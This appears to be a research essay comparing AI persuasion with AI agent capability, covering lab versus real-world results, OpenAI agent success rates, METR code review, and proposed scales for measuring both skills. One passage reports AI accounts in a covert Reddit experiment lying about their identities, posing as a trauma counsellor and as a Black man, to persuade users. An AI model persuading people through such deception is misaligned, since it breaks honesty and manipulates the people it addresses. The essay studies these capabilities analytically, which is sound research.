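| Tools | One group with an AI assistant and one without | One group with the same assistant and one without |

Expertise is the hardest of these to match, because no common ranking shows which programmer is as skilled as a champion debater. Years in the job are only a rough substitute. Each group should also get the time its work normally takes. This doesn't have to be the same number of minutes, since a software project takes much longer than a doorstep appeal.

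Researchers would also have to publish enough detail for readers to check the match. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, recruitment and resources, and any differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as scores from earlier models. A similar explanation would make AutomationBench more informative.

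The closest match so far may be between Hackenburg and colleagues' professional canvassers and METR's contractors. Both groups had relevant experience but worked in unfamiliar conditions: the canvassers typed instead of talking, and the contractors worked on projects they didn't know. The match is still poor, because the canvassers had higher basic pay and a week to prepare, while the contractors started with little knowledge of the task. The canvassers therefore had an advantage over the contractors, yet the AI still beat them.

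## Whether either number predicts effects in real use

AI has out-persuaded professional canvassers and champion debaters in experiments. But Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, gave a best guess that outside experiments AI was more persuasive than the median human and less persuasive than the median professional at work, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. That would put AI well below the best human persuaders.

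The experiments alone would support a higher rating. Linch lowered it because AI persuasion seems to have had much less reach and impact than professional-level skill would produce. This is a general impression rather than a measurement, and Linch holds it with moderate uncertainty. Impact could also be low because few people have seriously tried to use AI to persuade, in which case it would be weak evidence of AI's skill.

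Part of the disagreement with the experiments comes from Linch's definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships, capturing attention, shaping what whole groups believe and inventing new ideologies. A typed conversation about the monarchy tests very little of this. AI could therefore be better than professionals at what researchers have tested and worse at the rest, even if its tested skills carry over fully to real use.

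### Whether tests understate the models

Experiments may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. Linch compares two results for GPT-4o. In OpenAI's test, raters put its arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies from r/ChangeMyView. In the covert Zurich test on the forum, the AI accounts reached about the 98th. Linch treats the difference, which is more than a standard deviation, as a sign that the laboratory test was too weak.

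The percentiles don't support that conclusion by themselves, because OpenAI's percentile is a win rate. A persuader that wins 78% of single comparisons could easily be more persuasive on average than 98% of individual users. However, the Zurich system did get more out of its models by drafting several replies to each post and publishing only the best.

Linch was more struck by how easily the accounts lied. One posed as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Researchers who must be honest with participants can't test that kind of persuasion, but a propagandist can use it. The experiments may therefore underestimate what a dishonest user could achieve, even if they overestimate the effect of ordinary use.

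### Getting an audience

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but argues that persuading someone is easier than getting their attention or shifting a view they already hold. Researchers get people's attention by paying them to talk to a chatbot.

In the AI Security Institute's study, which Simon thinks is probably the largest public one, more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with 19 models. Their attitudes moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages, depending on the model. A message would therefore have about the same total effect as a conversation if it reached one and a half times as many people, and people can read a message in seconds.

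The same reasoning applies to AI's lead over people. Suppose a campaign invites 100,000 people to chat with an AI and 2,000 accept. If the AI moves each of them by 12.9 points, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the average movement across everyone invited is about a quarter of a point. Professional canvassers, who moved their listeners 6.9 points, would match that average if they could get about 3,700 people to talk. Most of the movement would fade within months. The AI could hold all its conversations at once, though, while the canvassers would need weeks.

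The cost of reaching an audience limits how much a campaign gains from AI persuasion, even though writing the messages costs almost nothing. Simon cites research by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million would persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters with AI, a substantial gain over the roughly 10,000 it would persuade by traditional methods.

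### How little ordinary campaigning achieves

Human parity is a low absolute standard if people persuade almost nobody. In *The Minimal Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections.

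They found two exceptions. Campaigns had some effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Contacting voters long before election day also had some effect when researchers measured it immediately, but that effect faded.

An AI that matched these campaigns would have reached human parity without changing any votes on average, and one that was "twice as persuasive" would also have changed none. The $100 estimate depends on traditional campaigning persuading some voters, so it can't describe a typical general election if Kalla and Broockman are right.

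Human persuaders also do much better in experiments than in elections. The canvassers who moved opinions by 6.9 points had willing listeners and argued about policies, which are easier to reconsider than a choice between parties. Simon cites another experiment, in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which conversations with AI shifted preferences between candidates more than traditional video advertisements do. This shows that AI can also affect the harder choice between candidates, but video advertisements usually have very little effect.

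### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Companies can record what agents do at work, so the evidence on their real use is better than the evidence on persuasion. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that, without human help, agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. The rate for the longer tasks had been 13% in March.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives further rates from the same report, for August to October:

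| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

An agent could thus be fairly dependable for one researcher and a nuisance for the next, even though both work at the same company.

The rates are estimates because nobody at OpenAI marks every task as a pass or a fail. In its September report, OpenAI described using an AI system to check researchers' sessions with agents for evidence of whether the task had succeeded. The analysis sorted tasks by how long a person would have needed and left out those with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI has since updated the method, but the September version shows how sensitive such estimates can be to leaving out uncertain cases. If 40 of every 100 tasks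 had no clear outcome and agents succeeded at 46% of the others, the true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%.

The September analysis also counted tasks as successful when a human had intervened, and this happened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November rates exclude such cases, so combining the two reports into a single trend would be misleading.

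Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate to agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices might explain part of the improvement. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will give them more of that work, which raises the success rate, but they may also come to trust agents with harder work, which lowers it.

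OpenAI also asked researchers to compare its newest internal model with human help. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 (96%) would rather work with the model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The survey was small, and the respondents were judging their employer's model. Even so, nearly all of them preferred the same agents that had failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. If agent results were normally reported as comparisons with a person, AI agents might look as far ahead of people as AI persuaders do.

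### Naam's nine and sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used company data to test what benchmarks predict. He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He compared these lengths with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index, so Naam could extend the pattern to newer models.

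The extended benchmark trend gave a horizon of about 6 hours at Google, 41 times the real 9 minutes, and about 9 hours at OpenAI, 33 times the real 16 minutes.

Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to be fair to the agents, because researchers sometimes give them ambiguous or impossible tasks and the tools they rely on sometimes break. The size of these two adjustments is a matter of judgment, but Naam thinks the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

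A larger problem is that METR bases task length on how long newcomers to a project take, while a company would naturally think of how long its own experts need. Naam acknowledges that this difference could account for a factor of up to ten. A full factor of ten would leave a three- or fourfold gap. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which would leave a gap of about two- to eightfold. Agents would still do worse at work than on the benchmark, but most of the apparent drop would come from comparing newcomers' times with experts' times.

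The choice of 80% also matters. One can draw a curve like METR's through OpenAI's two success rates for each month by treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October | About 2 hours 15 minutes | About 16 minutes |

Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% column depends on extending that curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. Still, the table shows how two people could disagree about the same records. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, which fits Naam's argument that real progress is far slower than the forecasts. The 50% horizon grew more than two and a half times, doubling about every five months, which is not very far from the 3.6 months on METR's benchmark.

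An agent can also be useful with a success rate below 80%. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task that the agent has a 46% chance of completing, and needs 20 minutes to check the result. The agent saves about an hour on average, even if every failure is worthless. If checking takes an hour and a half, the researcher loses about seven minutes on average. TechRadar notes that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so the time spent checking may matter as much as the success rate.

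This may be how short 80% horizons can coexist with large effects on research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated AI progress at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution. Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it. If METR is right, agents that often fail have already had a very large effect in real use.

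### Code judged as a whole

Benchmark tasks differ from jobs in ways that favour agents. METR describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work because they are self-contained and a program can score them. Citing METR's original paper, Witkin adds that the tasks involve no other agents and seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and that mistakes rarely carry a penalty. In a job, a mistake such as deleting the wrong file can't always be undone by starting over.

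METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with human review. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two open-source software projects, each of which had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to use.

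Four of those 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR's staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix the passing submissions, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to resolve the issues from scratch. A score of zero therefore leaves out a good deal of useful work.

These conditions were strict because both projects are large and mature, with high standards for documentation and testing, and METR gave the agent only basic tools. With 18 tasks, the 38% could also have been 19% or 57%. The model dates from early 2025, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current agents.

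METR's later study of SWE-bench Verified used real maintainers and more code. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them.

The agents' acceptance rate was, on average, 35 percentage points below their automatic score. The gap shrank to 24 points when METR expressed the agents' acceptance rate as a share of the human one. Nearly a third of the original gap therefore reflected how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were, even with work that had once been good enough.

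METR also found that acceptance rates were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than automatic scores. It considers this evidence weak, and the difference was no longer significant when the analysis included only the best model at each time. If the difference were confirmed, benchmark gains would become steadily less useful for predicting usable code.

### Whether one skill loses more

AI systems are less effective at both persuasion and agentic tasks in real use than in tests, for different reasons. A persuasive system needs people to listen and to stay persuaded long enough to act. An agent usually has a willing user, but the instructions may be vague, necessary facts may be known only to a colleague, and someone has to check the work.

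The losses aren't comparable, even when written as percentages. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 15% of the AI's effect on opinions remained after several months. In METR's code review, maintainers accepted about half of the agents' passing work. In Naam's comparison, agents at OpenAI managed about 3% of the task length that benchmarks predicted. Agency therefore loses less than persuasion by the code review, but far more by Naam's calculation. A point of opinion, an accepted change and a minute of expert time have no common unit, and each study covers only part of the difference between test results and real use.

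Human performance also changes outside the test. Agents do worse relative to experienced staff unless somebody tells them what the staff already know about the project and its customers. Human persuaders, like AI, mostly no longer have an audience that is paid to listen. An AI could therefore remain more persuasive than human strangers even if neither changed many minds, but it might not be more persuasive than people the listener already trusts.

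The evidence is also much thinner for persuasion. OpenAI can examine thousands of dollars' worth of agent use per researcher every day, while a campaign seldom knows whether or why a voter changed their mind. The Zurich test measured changes of opinion outside the laboratory, but its audience had asked for arguments. No study here follows the same AI persuader from a controlled experiment to an ordinary audience, so the evidence doesn't reliably show whether persuasion or agency loses more between testing and real use.

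## Attempts to put different skills on one scale

Changed opinions and accepted code have no common unit, so comparing persuasion and agency directly requires a scale that applies to both. Researchers have proposed scales based on the share of people an AI outperforms, its level in a ranked series of abilities, the mental demands of the tasks it can do, and the time experts would need to do those tasks.

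### Percentile levels

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading every skill by percentile. They wanted a common language for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
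| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The levels apply to single skills as well as to whole systems. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, which is at level 4 only in the board game Go.

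Current AI outperformed every individual persuader in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so it would rank as at least Exceptional at persuading strangers in typed conversations. Agents are harder to rank because researchers seldom test enough people on the same tasks. OS-Marathon's human baseline came from five people, but it takes at least 100 to tell the 99th percentile from the 98th. Testing that many people on an eight-hour task would take at least 800 hours of skilled work.

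The distance between levels is also larger for skills in which people differ more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation in skill between persuaders is about 0.7 points on their 100-point opinion scale. If skill follows a bell curve, the 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the 50th, so an AI could move from Competent to Exceptional by shifting its listeners' opinions about 1.6 points further.

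Morris and colleagues compare an AI only with adults who have the skill in question. For example, they would compare its English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This rule is easy to apply to programming, which most adults can't do, but harder to apply to persuasion, which nearly every adult has done.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's successor to the framework, has a different comparison group. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes giving the same tests, with the same tools, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of people the AI outperforms.

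Both skills would then have the same comparison group, but rare skills would look more advanced. Suppose one adult in 20 can program. An AI that matches the median programmer would move from the 50th percentile among programmers to the 97.5th in the whole sample. Its percentile for persuasion would change much less, because most people already count as having that skill.

The faculties don't correspond one to one with persuasion and agency either. Persuasion is only one part of social cognition, which also includes skills such as reading facial expressions, so an AI could score poorly on social cognition even if it were more persuasive than any human. Agents rely on planning, tool use and problem solving, which belong to three different faculties. Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only for hypothetical systems, and they acknowledge large gaps in the available tests of social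 cognition.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) also compares AI with people, but states the result as a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult. A reader could easily mistake the score for a success rate. The scale also stops at the human level, so it cannot show that an AI persuades better than people do.

### The OECD's ladders

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI as it stood in November 2024 on nine scales, each with five levels described in words. At level 5, AI can replicate every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took five years to develop the scales. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them.

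AI scored 2 for both social interaction and problem solving. If these stand for persuasion and agency, the two had the same score in late 2024. If persuasion belongs under language instead, where AI scored 3, it was one level ahead of agency.

Social interaction is a poor proxy for persuasion, though. The experts gave GPT-4o a 2 because it had a strong social memory but no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. Sony's robot dog, AIBO, also got a 2, for a different set of abilities. In the same month, the Zurich researchers began their test on Reddit, in which replies from GPT-4o and similar models reached as high as the 99th percentile of regular users, a result nobody would expect from AIBO.

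The same level on two scales may also represent different amounts of progress. The experts put abilities AI already had on the lower levels and those it lacked on the upper ones, which is partly why every rating was a 2 or a 3. They also placed similar abilities at different levels. Critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale, but critical thinking appears only at level 5 of the language scale. The OECD acknowledges that future versions may need to harmonise the scales.

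Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes a later step, in which the OECD compares AI's capability levels with those that occupations require. Researchers could use this comparison to judge whether AI is closer to meeting the requirements of a fundraiser or of a programmer. The answer would still depend on whether falling one level short in social interaction is as serious as falling one level short in problem solving.

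### Rating tasks by what they demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the tasks instead of from people. Their system, called ADeLe, works in four steps:

1. Written guidelines describe 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, social cognition and knowledge of natural science. Each demand has a scale from 0 (none) to 5 and above.
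2. A language model, GPT-4o, uses the guidelines to rate each task on every scale. Zhou and colleagues applied it to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings agreed by five people.
3. The AI being tested attempts the questions. For each scale, the researchers keep the questions on which no other demand is higher, and fit a curve to the AI's success rate at each level.
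4. The AI's ability on that scale is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

This removes much of the effect of the designers' choice of tasks. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the relevant science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If the testers included 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, its score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. A system's ability also does not depend on which other AI systems or people took the test.

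ADeLe also separates long tasks from hard ones. One scale, Volume, rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Ten simple additions have a higher Volume than one but require no more skill at arithmetic. An expense report with 20 receipts would probably rate high on Volume and low on reasoning, while a conversation with a sceptical voter might rate high on social cognition and verbal expression. Researchers could compare a task's ratings with an AI's abilities to predict whether the AI would fail and identify which ability it lacked.

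These scales can't yet do this well for persuasion or agency. The questions are all text, the battery includes no agent tasks or full social interaction, and most of the benchmarks demand no social cognition. A more basic problem for persuasion is that *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* defines the demands as what a fully competent solver must satisfy to produce a correct answer, but even an excellent argument can fail because of who hears it. Zhou and colleagues designed the steps within each scale to be comparable, but level 4 in social cognition isn't necessarily as advanced as level 4 in logic.

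### Experts with a time limit

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed comparing AI with experts who have a fixed amount of time. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when the experts have time t. The examples include both skills:

| Time for the experts | Persuasion and related skills | Agent work |
|---|---|---|
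| 1 minute | Justifying an opinion | Blurring an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Writing a short article | Doing online errands |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal | Developing a new app |
| 1 month | | Founding a startup |

This is hard to apply to persuasion because it is unclear whether the time t should include preparation. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI beat elite debaters in conversations that typically took 14 minutes, but the debaters had also spent an average of eight hours preparing, so t could be 14 minutes or more than eight hours. On RE-Bench's research problems, the agents of 2024 were ahead of experts at two hours and slightly behind at eight. An AI persuader from 2026 therefore looks less advanced than an agent from 2024 if only the conversation counts, and more advanced if preparation counts too.

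A commenter on Ngo's post objected that an expert's one-second answer can draw on years of thinking. A physicist, for example, could instantly answer questions about string theory that AI at the time couldn't answer at all. Ngo replied that it would be unfair to use questions from one expert's own specialised research. But such private knowledge is common in persuasion. A woman who has known her brother for 30 years may need only a minute to talk him out of quitting his job.

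The commenter also pointed out that tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but the commenter expected AI to become capable of the summary far sooner. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't become capable of all tasks of the same length at once, but expected the gaps to be shorter than people would otherwise think.

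### How human time relates to difficulty

METR's time horizons depend on the same link between time and difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this link in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026) by reanalysing METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks.

METR's curves assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a given AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship instead:

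log-odds of success = AI's ability − β × f(log2 of human time)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and β is a slope shared by all the systems. The function f converts human time into difficulty. If f were a straight line, the formula would match a version of METR's curve. Nguyen and Fithian used a curve that can bend but never falls, so a longer task can't be easier on average.

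The fuller model gives each task its own difficulty, which can be above or below the curve, and allows for similarities between related tasks. It also accounts for the similarity between an AI's repeated attempts at the same task. In METR's data, 83% of sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, while a model that treats attempts as independent predicted about 60%. Eight failures at one task are therefore much weaker evidence than one failure at each of eight tasks.

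The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its length, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 therefore gains much less ability than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

When METR expanded its task set, its time horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Both figures are on the flat part of the curve, so a very small change in measured ability could have caused the drop.

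To check their models, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on those families. Both the simple and the fuller versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves were nearly the same for the strongest systems, so the finding barely changes the current estimates for those systems.

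METR's human times may help explain the flat stretch. On short tasks, many testers spent much of their time on instructions and submission rules, which might have little to do with how hard the task is for AI. The times are also noisy, and METR estimated in March 2026 that 80% of individual timings were within about a factor of three of a task's true length. That much noise could blur the difference between 5-minute and 15-minute tasks, but it wouldn't explain why the curve is flat only in this range.

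Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted the systems' abilities without converting them to human time, the resulting chart was, after rescaling, almost identical to METR's. METR's chart may therefore be a good guide to ability on these tasks even where the times it gives in minutes are misleading.

The study implies that, for any scale built on human effort, researchers have to measure how effort relates to difficulty in each field and over the whole range they want to use. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could turn flat or steep again beyond METR's longest tasks in that set, which took about 30 hours. The step from a one-week to a two-week horizon could therefore be unusually easy or hard. ADeLe's Volume scale and Ngo's ladder have the same weakness if readers treat equal multiples of time as equal steps.

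In other fields, human time may predict difficulty poorly. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding and another study, covering many kinds of paid work, that both found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success.

Effort is an especially awkward measure for persuasion. Human persuaders converted 24% to 34% of opponents in conversations of about 14 minutes, or roughly 40 to 60 minutes of conversation per convert. But converting an opponent isn't therefore a one-hour task, because the persuaders spent most of that time on people who didn't change their minds, and talking to one of them for an hour might not have helped.

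### A difficulty scale for persuasion

Persuasion researchers have no agreed equivalent of METR's task lengths. Without one, nobody can tell whether an AI that persuades 48% of its listeners has done something hard. A scale could rate each attempt by how firmly the listener holds the opposite view, how much they would have to give up to take the requested action, and how long the change has to last.

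| Step | Prior view | Cost of the action | How long the change must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No firm view | Changing a rating on a form | Until the end of the session |
| 2 | Leans the other way | Giving up a pound or a few minutes | A week |
| 3 | Firmly holds the opposite view | Giving up a day's pay, or switching a vote | Six months |
| 4 | The opposite view is part of their identity, such as a religion | Giving up a job or their savings | Years |

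Most experiments so far are near the top of this table, where persuasion is easiest. Anthropic's 2024 test of written arguments was at step 1 in all three columns. In Hackenburg and colleagues' work, opponents started at step 2 or 3 for prior view, but the main result was at step 1 for cost and duration. Their donation experiment reached step 2 for cost, and their follow-up months later was around step 3 for duration, by which time the effects had mostly faded.

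Changing someone's vote in a general election is probably around step 3 for prior view and cost, which would fit Kalla and Broockman's finding that human campaigns have almost no effect on how people vote in these elections.

Researchers would have to decide what counts as success before measuring difficulty. If success means moving someone along a 100-point scale, strong opponents may look easier to persuade than mild supporters, because they have more room to move. If it means getting someone to cross the midpoint, strong opponents are harder to persuade.

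They would also need to check the steps against data, as Nguyen and Fithian did with human time. Success rates should fall from one step to the next, and the size of each fall would show how far apart the steps are. With 300 conversations for each of the 16 combinations of prior view and cost, researchers could measure every success rate to within about 6 percentage points. The total of 4,800 conversations would be a quarter of the number in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Researchers could question the same listeners again later to measure how long the changes lasted. Ethics committees would probably reject the bottom row, because it would involve persuading people to give up their savings.

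Another problem is that listeners can't be reset. METR can give every agent an identical copy of a task, but someone who has just heard one persuader is a different audience for the next. Researchers can therefore estimate how hard it is to persuade a type of listener, but not one particular person. The three columns also may not add up to a single number. Nobody knows whether it is harder to get a committed vegetarian to rate meat more favourably or to get an indifferent stranger to donate £100. Until there is evidence, three separate ratings, as in ADeLe, would be safer than a total.

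### Reporting both skills in the same way

Even without a common difficulty scale, researchers could report the same information for both skills. Existing results already fill much of such a table:

| | Persuasion: opponents converted by Hackenburg and colleagues' AI | Agency: Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 48% | 51%, predicted |
| Matched human rate | 24% to 34%, depending on the group | 36%, predicted |
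| Spread | Persuaders' skill has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points on the opinion scale | 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length |
| Difficulty | Listener opposes the policy; no cost; measured immediately | Takes a person about four and a half hours |
| Conditions | Text chat of about 14 minutes with paid strangers; AI at full speed | Mostly software tasks with automatic scoring; testers new to the project |

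The spread row needs the most work because one entry describes differences in skill and the other describes noise in the times. Individual success rates for the persuaders and testers would be more useful. The persuasion column should also include the share of opponents who change sides after a neutral chat, since some people change their answers without being persuaded. For AutomationBench, the first row would contain 54% and the second would be empty.

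The first two rows are enough for a rough comparison, because subtracting people's log-odds from the AI's in the item-response formula cancels out task difficulty. On this scale, the AI leads people by 0.6 to 1.1 units in persuasion and by 0.6 units on METR's tasks, while GPT-5.4 trails people by 3.6 units on OS-Marathon.

One unit on the log-odds scale multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 for both persuasion and agency, but this may take a much larger gain in skill for one than for the other. If listeners' moods and prior views decide most conversations, even a large advantage in skill will change the odds only slightly. Difficulty also cancels out only if the same things are equally hard for people and AI. GPT-5 did better than the testers on METR's one-hour tasks but worse on the 16-hour ones, so its lead in these units depends on task length.
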